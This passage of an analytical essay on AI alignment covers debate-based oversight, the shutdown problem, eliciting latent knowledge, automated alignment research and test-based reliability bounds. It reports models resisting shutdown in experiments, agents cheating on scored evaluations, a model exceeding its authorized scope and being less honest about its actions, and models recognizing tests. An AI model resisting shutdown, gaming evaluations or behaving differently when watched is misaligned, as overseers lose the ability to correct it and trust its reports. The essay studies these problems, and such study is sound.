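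Debate can make a shared error more harmful, because training rewards a debater for finding it. Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of questions, scattered at random. If a lying debater can steer the argument to any of 200 final questions, there is an 87% chance that the judges are wrong about at least one of them. An honest opponent can steer too, so the liar may not reach a question the judges get wrong, but we can no longer assume that their error rate in debates is 1%.

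*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, one of Irving's own posts, predicts that training will concentrate an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also warns that debate may not work because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

### Allowing for some shared mistakes

Irving had worked on this problem before the conference. He wrote in a comment that systematic human bias can make the scheme unsafe even if the AIs learn to debate exactly as intended. His *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that judges are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

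The post then adds a rule to the debate. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives whatever Bob overrules. Bob can overrule a single judgement that her case depends on, but if 70 out of 100 separate judgements support it, she still has a majority after he overrules 19 of them.

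This suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question. Debate can work even when judges share mistakes, including unanimous ones, provided the mistakes are rare enough and true claims have arguments that don't depend on any small set of judgements. Coin flips don't meet the first condition because they are wrong half the time.

But the error rate depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that fall almost entirely within that 1%. Irving points this out himself. A commenter also worried that the questions relevant to any one debate are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every one of them and defeat true claims as well as false ones.

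Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. One reply was to have a larger, more expert team spend longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until the AIs stop making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. That would set ε near the highest level that still allows useful work, which may be lower than safety requires.

### Does every plan need a good judge?

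Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that bad judges are a problem for every plan. Even if people did all the alignment research themselves, they would disagree, and someone would have to decide who was right. Byrnes would therefore assess debate assuming an unusually careful and perceptive judge, and treat getting such a person into the job as a separate problem. He suggested that someone who could eventually work out a sound plan alone might get there much faster by judging debates.

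Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't trust even himself as the judge, because an AI clever enough to solve alignment is clever enough to fool him about whether it has. He cites an essay contest as evidence that groups judge arguments badly. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy held the contest for essays disputing its forecasts about AI, and he says all the prizes went to essays arguing for later AGI or lower risks, which he considers the wrong direction. But the contest is weak evidence about debate, because no opponent answered each essay. One reader also pointed out that mathematicians settle most questions by argument and mostly do fine.

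Byrnes is right that every plan relies on human judgement somewhere, but debate places particularly high demands on that judgement because training searches for whatever persuades the judge. Byrnes doubts that debate will work for a different reason. He expects the AIs to be either too weak to have good ideas about aligning a superintelligence or strong enough to subvert the arrangement.

Supporters of debate also argue that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a large Sudoku. But checking can be the harder task. One commenter quoted the programmer Joel Spolsky, who wrote in 2000 that code is harder to read than to write. The commenter would be more confident in a program he had written himself than in one written by an AI, which might have hidden side effects. Debate is supposed to help because a second AI can point to the bad line, but that AI has to be able to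 find the line, and the judge has to recognize that it is bad.

Another commenter mentioned a way to get the right answer from a group even when most of its members are wrong. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described it in 2017 as choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. For example, a researcher asks people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expect others to answer. Suppose 65% say yes and expect only 10% of people to say no. The other 35% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect many people to get this wrong and predict that only 30% will say no. The average prediction is that 17% will say no. Since 35% do, the method picks "no", which is correct.

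The method works because some people know the answer and also know that most others don't. It can't help with the Emperor's nose, since nobody has seen it. It can also pick a wrong answer if an error is more common than people expect. For questions about superintelligence, it would need a well-informed minority among the judges, though we wouldn't need to know in advance who they were.

### Obfuscated arguments

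Even a perfect judge can't help if neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments.

Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If only one is false, he has a one in ten chance of choosing it. Alice then splits the range he chose into ten more. After six rounds, he has a one in a million chance of having chosen the false claim every time,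 so he will almost certainly fail to refute her in the debate.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already introduced debates in which an honest AI can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even if its opponent uses vastly more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check, which loses much of the benefit of examining only one branch.

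In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right about the direction. They continue with the claim she chose, and a person judges the last one.

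In the example, suppose that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither AI has any idea which. Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Because she can't tell which claim is false either, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero.

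The authors prove that a correct answer is the prover's best strategy under these assumptions:

1. Whether the answer is yes or no, there is a proof of it that could be checked with the help of human judgement, and that judgement is correct.
2. The proof splits repeatedly into a small, fixed number of subclaims, q. The limit they prove on the estimator's computing contains a factor of 8^q, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten.
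3. An honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly.
4. The argument is *stable*. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability δ of being changed, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρδ, where ρ is a fairly small number.
5. The estimator can call on the prover's abilities and has somewhat more computing power. Irving explains that the two should be the same or similar models, because a much stronger prover could hide flaws from the estimator.
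6. Training leads to a strategy for the prover that is close to the best available, given that the estimator will respond as well as it can.

For example, if a drug worked in two-thirds of its studies, reversing that majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with q steps, all of them essential, ρ is q, as the union bound implies. Stability is therefore easier to achieve for conclusions with many separate supports than for long chains of reasoning. An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose even though it is right, but the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover.

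The theorem allows the third and fourth assumptions to fail only rarely. For an argument with ten levels and ρ = 2, guaranteeing a correct answer 95% of the time requires each to hold on all but about five questions in a million. More frequent failures may be tolerable in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that.

An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. The paper's last three authors found and corrected the error.

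Yudkowsky questions the first assumption. Prover-estimator debate addresses flaws that the debaters can't find, but he is asking about flaws that an honest debater points out and the judge dismisses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

### What the experiments have found

Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate also helped AI judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

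According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI. In all four games, the success rate fell as the AI grew stronger.

Two experiments from October 2026 tested human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what people believed before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a difference that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = .028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, that rise is no evidence of a real effect. Weaker AI judges sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

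In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetoric can mislead judges. They used an AI to write 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect they thought was guilty.

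On average, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few judges to be sure that any single trick worked. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

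The researchers kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. They also told the AIs which tricks to use. An AI trained to win might find better ones, or an honest opponent might learn to expose the tricks.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this to speaking order. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the difference could come from the stories. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was about 52%, barely better than chance. The stories were difficult because the researchers chose the innocent suspects whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

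None of this shows how people would judge a debate between AIs far more capable than themselves. Irving also thinks that most experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments.

### A premise about the judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out four conditions that developers would have to show are met before relying on debate to keep an AI from sabotaging research inside an AI company. The AI must have become good at debating, being good at debating must mean that it is mostly honest, it must not become much less honest once it is in use, and the work must be able to tolerate some errors. Yudkowsky's question is about the second condition, which fails if judges reward false arguments often enough.

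He thinks asking his question is almost exactly like looking for the part of a perpetual-motion machine that breaks the laws of physics. The comparison is fair if judges' verdicts are random, because no set of rules can get the truth from verdicts unrelated to it. But people's verdicts do carry some information, and no known law limits how much of it a well-designed debate can extract. His question therefore doesn't refute debate, but it does show that debate depends on judges being wrong rarely enough, on the questions trained debaters lead them to, for true arguments to win. Nobody yet knows whether people can meet that condition when judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

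## The record of alignment attempts as evidence

The record of alignment attempts is mixed, though pessimists often say that debate's predecessors and rivals have all failed too. Critics have rejected some schemes on paper by describing situations in which the schemes would go wrong. Developers have tried other methods on real models, and many of those helped.

### The shutdown button

One run of failures on paper concerns an AI that lets people switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an AI that maximizes a *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

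1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Any new AIs it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A simple proposal is to give the AI a fixed reward, c, for shutting down when told to. Suppose it expects 100 points from its normal goal if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance somebody will press the shutdown button. It could cut that chance to 10% by deceiving the programmers, but would then get only 99 points if it keeps running. Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c, and deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 99 + 0.1c, so deception scores higher if c is below 97.75. If the AI could instead raise the chance to 90% for the same one-point loss, perhaps by behaving alarmingly, that would score higher than leaving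 them alone if c is above 100.25.

The programmers would have to set c between those two values, and the gap shrinks as manipulation gets easier. The right value also changes over time. If the AI wins a lottery and can suddenly achieve much more by running, a reward that used to be high enough becomes too low.

*Utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, keeps adjusting the reward so that shutting down is always worth what the AI would have expected from carrying on. The value of any action is then

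expected score from the normal goal after that action, given that nobody presses the button

The AI no longer gains anything by preventing a press, but it now chooses its actions as if nobody would ever press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrated the problem with a coin toss. Suppose the AI scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. On tails, the arm presses the button and the AI receives 10 in compensation. The AI therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

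The same formula violates the fourth requirement. Suppose the AI is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery obey the shutdown button would take some effort and bring no benefit in a future where nobody presses the button, so the AI won't do it, even if the effort is tiny.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about consequences might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because compensating the AI so that it has no reason to resist shutdown also removes its reason to preserve the shutdown button. They concluded that the problem was "wide open".

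Several later papers found faults in the same technique. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that a naive version can still leave the AI with a reason to avoid situations where someone could press the button. *Human Control* (2023) proved that utility indifference works under certain conditions, but noted that the AI may still build other AIs that resist correction. *Absolutist AI* (2023) called research on the problem "something of an impasse" and blamed the difficulty of balancing the two rewards. These papers all examine one idea, so they shouldn't count as three more failed attempts.

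### Ways around the impasse

More recent proposals change the AI's goal more radically. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI no final goal except being shut down. Such an AI might threaten people to make them press the shutdown button, but they argue that developers can overcome this danger. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the one about new AIs. If this is right, the series of failures in theory may already have ended, though proving that a goal meets the requirements doesn't show that training will produce an AI with that goal.

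Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. In small grid games where pressing a button prolonged the game, the agents learned to choose almost evenly between long and short games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this neutrality can greatly reduce an agent's performance. If a short game allows one coin and a long one allows 100, an ordinary agent prolongs the game and collects 100, while a neutral agent prolongs it half the time and averages about 50.

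Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. The theorems describe what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an AI that cares at all about what people want may comply. He compares such an AI to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. The comparison assumes that training will give AIs at least some concern for people, which is part of what Yudkowsky disputes.

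Thorstad reviews a shutdown experiment by Palisade Research. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Schlatter's team told it that shutting down took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

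A clear instruction fixes most of the problem in these models, which are not much like the AI in the 2015 paper. But nothing important depended on the maths problems in the test. Thorstad points out that the test is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions could lead to catastrophe. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that an AI would comply.

### Finding out what an AI knows

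Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a different problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief tampers with a camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while people watching the screen still see it. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the AI knows.

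People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that gives the AI's own view gives the same answers as one that gives whatever a person would conclude from the screen. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when an honest reporter matters most.

The report proposed ways of training the honest reporter and, for each one, looked for any conceivable case in which the training would produce the other reporter. The table summarizes four of these exchanges.

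| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Favour simple reporters, because simulating a person is complicated | The AI may think so differently from people that translating its knowledge is even more complicated |
| Favour fast reporters, because simulating a person takes a lot of computing | Translating the AI's knowledge may take longer |
| Have other AIs help people understand what is happening in the vault | The AI may rely on concepts that people can't learn even with help |
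| Favour reporters whose answers are useful to another AI | The reporter may hide useful information in the wording of misleading answers |

These proposals all failed because the training data can't distinguish the two reporters. Every proposal therefore needs some other reason for training to prefer the honest one, and someone can imagine a case where that reason favours the wrong one. The shutdown proposals failed instead because the programmers, though free to choose any utility function, couldn't write one with the right incentives. Solving either problem might not solve the other.

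A conceivable counterexample is also weaker evidence than a failed test. Suppose people would find one for every method that fails in practice, but also for 90% of the methods that work. Finding a counterexample would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of failure. ARC chose the strict standard of rejecting any method with a conceivable counterexample because it wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

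Experiments on real models have been more encouraging. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then tried to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89% of the performance gap between the truthful and untruthful conditions, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. However, the researchers knew the answers to all of these questions, so they could check the results, which nobody could do with the diamond.

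### Ten successes by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, power-seeking and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and tried again.

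The score on each test was the percentage by which training narrowed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 41% for power-seeking, 82% for deception and 96% for *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For every fault, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

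For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 for each fault, so the optimizer's curse applies, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent tried to exploit the curse by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. The results on tests that the agents never saw are better evidence that the methods work.

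As a side effect, the models also got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check for damage would reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This setup is closer to what developers would need from automated research, in which each AI helps align a stronger one, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

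Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research that is hard to check. The tests only approximate how a model behaves in use, and nobody knows whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. New or rare faults have no tests, so the agents would have nothing to optimize. They also warn that an AI trying harder to cheat might manipulate the evaluation.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

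A month later, a much more capable model failed its developer's tests. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The misbehaviour counts as a failure of OpenAI's training methods, but also as a success for the tests, which found it before the release. The tests can therefore detect at least some misbehaviour, but this result doesn't show how often they would miss a model that behaved well only during testing.

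OpenAI's decision also used a stricter standard than the Anthropic study. Chen and colleagues counted any improvement as progress, including a method that closed about a quarter of the gap for sycophancy. If success meant reliably good behaviour, most of their ten successes would probably be failures. GPT-6.1 Astra might count as a success if OpenAI's training only had to make it behave better than an untrained model.

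### Choosing what to count

The estimated success rate of alignment attempts depends on the *reference class*, the set of cases that someone treats as comparable. The common-obstacle model shows how much this choice matters. As in the earlier example, suppose there is a 20% chance that one obstacle would defeat every attempt, and that each attempt otherwise has a 10% chance of success.

In early 2022, ARC held a contest on the latent-knowledge problem that attracted 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes for promising ideas, but none of the proposals fully solved the problem. Many of the prize-winning ideas were similar, so suppose the entries count as only six independent attempts.

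| What counts as an attempt | Record | Chance of a common obstacle | Chance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a measured fault in a present model | 10 successes | 0% | 92% |
| Solving the latent-knowledge problem, with every contest entry independent | 197 failures | Almost 100% | Less than 1 in 2 billion |
| Solving the latent-knowledge problem, with the entries worth six attempts | 6 failures | 32% | 7% |
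| Aligning a superintelligence | No trials | 20% | 8% |

Laplace's rule gives 92% because ten successes in a row make a 10% success rate very implausible. Even 92% is generous, because all ten successes used the same type of agent and the same procedure. If we count them as a single success, the rule gives 67%.

The last row covers the case people most want to know about, but it has no evidence, so its 8% is still the figure we assumed at the start. Both a critic who says that every scheme for aligning a superintelligence has failed and a supporter who says that alignment methods usually work are using a record from some other row.

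To apply those records to a superintelligence, we have to ask how likely they would be if there were an obstacle to aligning one. Suppose someone is 80% sure that an obstacle will defeat every scheme for aligning a superintelligence. She thinks the Anthropic results had a 60% chance if she is right and a 90% chance if she is wrong. The results are then 1.5 times as likely if she is wrong, so her credence falls to about 73%.

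If she treated the ten successes as independent and applied that ratio ten times, her credence would fall to about 6%. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* warns against this double-counting. Pessimists can make the same mistake with a list of failed proposals.

Someone else might expect the obstacle to appear only once an AI can deceive its makers and has a reason to. She would consider the Anthropic results equally likely whether or not the obstacle exists, so they give her no reason to change her mind. But she would need to say which results on weaker systems would count against the obstacle, since otherwise no experiment before the first critical try could count against it.

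### The forecasters' own records

No alignment scheme has been tried on a superintelligence, so we might look at how well arguments about AI have turned out in general. Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on AI timelines is a useful case because it argued that a whole method of forecasting could not work. Its main target was Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, which used comparisons with the brain to estimate when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median estimate was 2050.

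In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that 2050 was too late. But in the essay he also wrongly expected GPT models to level off soon. Before GPT-4 existed, he guessed that they would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". The reader who pointed out the mistake called his later praise of the essay's reasons "astonishingly false".

Other readers objected that he had misrepresented the forecast. A median of 2050 means a 50% chance of an earlier date, and Cotra's most likely single date was around 2040. The correction is fair, but a forecast can allow for an outcome and still do worse than one that gave it a higher probability. Suppose one forecaster gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and another gave 50%. If it arrived by then, the likelihood ratio would favour the second forecaster by 3.3 to 1.

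Yudkowsky had also misjudged the route to powerful AI in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower and more gradual progress. Yudkowsky's strongest argument was that an AI could improve itself repeatedly. Much of the progress instead came from developers applying far more computing power to general training methods. In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky concluded that Hanson's arguments had failed for a more boring reason than self-improvement, and sooner.

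Yudkowsky distinguished a wrong argument from "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", and thought he had made the second. He accepted that if he was wrong about other things, it might well be in similar ways. He and Ngo also discussed the argument's unstated premise that nothing else would make its subject less relevant. Ngo said this premise made the argument incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and said the lesson was to state such premises out loud. Ngo's description is more useful to anyone who has to rely on a prediction, because a valid argument about the wrong subject still gives the wrong answer.

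The shutdown theorems may have this fault, because they concern an AI that maximizes a utility function its programmers wrote, whereas today's developers train neural networks without writing down the networks' goals. Soares and colleagues anticipated this, and thought it quite likely that their framework would look "nothing like" the eventual one. The theorems are still valid, but a developer needs a further reason to think they apply to a particular model. A trained network could turn out to be easier to correct than the AI in the theorems, or harder.

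People who disagreed with Yudkowsky have made mistakes too. In 2021, he and Christiano predicted whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, while Christiano first said less than 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores. If we use 16% and 8% as their forecasts, the likelihood ratio is 2, so this result would raise a 50% credence that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster to 67%.

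Yudkowsky also guessed that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides in several cities, so the guess looks wrong. But he had called it very tentative, and a reader thought he meant cars that can drive anywhere.

These forecasts of what AI will be able to do give some idea of how far to trust each person's judgement about AI progress, but a good guess about a mathematics contest is weak evidence that someone can tell whether an alignment scheme will work. Christiano wanted a better comparison and offered to bet on almost any question about AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky replied that they might struggle to find a question to bet on, because he expected business as usual until the world suddenly started to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth up to that point. Their predictions could therefore be the same on many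 questions about the next few years.

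## Bounding the chance of failure by tests, proofs and estimates

A forecaster's record is weak evidence about any particular alignment scheme. To justify confidence in a scheme, its supporters need an upper bound on its chance of failing. The most direct way to get one is to test the system many times.

Suppose a system fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and n independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. It reaches 5% when

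(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* says that if a system passes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, that means less than one failure in a thousand trials. If one of the trials had failed, the 3 would become 4.7.

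"95% confidence" means that a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that we should be 95% sure the failure rate is that low. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that a system fails once in a thousand trials and 1% sure that it never fails. The clean record is 20 times as likely if the system never fails, but the critic should still be 83% sure that it fails once in a thousand trials.

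Whether one failure in a thousand is acceptable depends on how often people will use the system. Over 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. By the rule of three, they would have to run the copies for three times as long without a failure to show that the software was good enough.

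Requirements like this are not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that remain tend to be rarer and take longer to appear. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If it had kept falling at that pace, the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

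They also give a Bayesian version of the argument. If we start with no opinion about a program's failure rate and see it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a clean record of 1,000 hours supports even odds of another 1,000 hours without failure. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of clean testing or other strong grounds for confidence.

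Butler and Finelli found one exception. The number of tests needed depends on how many inputs the system will handle, so if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years.

This exception matters for alignment. Suppose an AI will have ten real opportunities to do irreversible harm, and we would accept a 1% chance that it takes any of them. By the union bound, a failure rate of one in a thousand per opportunity is low enough, so 3,000 clean trials would be enough. If there were only one opportunity, five clean trials would meet Yudkowsky's standard of a less than 50% chance of catastrophe, because a system that fails half the time passes all five only 3% of the time. Developers can easily run that many trials, but they can't easily make them similar enough to the real opportunities.

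### When trials do not resemble use

The rule of three bounds the failure rate under the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the bound holds in actual use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the cases the system will encounter, and that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If an AI behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, even zero failures in tests would not bound its failure rate in use.

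Trial and error can also break down without any deception. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes several ways this can happen. In one, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they make the program fail silently. Wentworth thinks training an AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss.

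If raters notice only one failure in ten, then by the rule of three, 3,000 trials with no noticed failures show only that the real failure rate is below one in a hundred, not one in a thousand. If further training then removes mainly the failures that raters notice, they will notice a smaller and smaller share of those that remain, and the bound will eventually become vacuous.

Two of Wentworth's other examples need different remedies. In the first, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. More trials of the generator would not help, because nobody would count the bomb risk as a failure. In the second, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use. Laboratory tests could have counted that harm as a failure,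 but they were too short to reveal it.

Wentworth argues that we will probably survive if trial and error works for AI, so research should concentrate on situations where it doesn't. That is a reasonable way to choose research topics, but not evidence that trial and error will fail. He considers the objection that companies hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity is still here, and answers that twentieth-century companies weren't powerful enough to wipe out humanity by accident.

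Current models sometimes recognize tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which discusses its GPT-6.2 models, reports on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about what a test is meant to detect. Models that did this often respected warnings *more* in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. So a test can rank models correctly even when it gives the wrong failure rate. But bounding the chance of failure requires the rate, and a model that respects warnings more in real use than in tests may still behave worse than it did in tests if it gets an opportunity to seize power.

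Building tests from real use can make them more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove the model's last reply from each, and have a new model write another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, this method correctly predicted in 92% of cases whether an error would become more or less common.

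The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) adds that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would still contain 5,000 examples. When the new model has to use software tools, another AI simulates the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial.

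Evidence about one model may not apply to its successor either. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. A new AI model is a much bigger change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems told *The Wall Street Journal* that the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra. A long clean record for GPT-6 Astra would have been misleading evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

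### Forecasting failures from near misses

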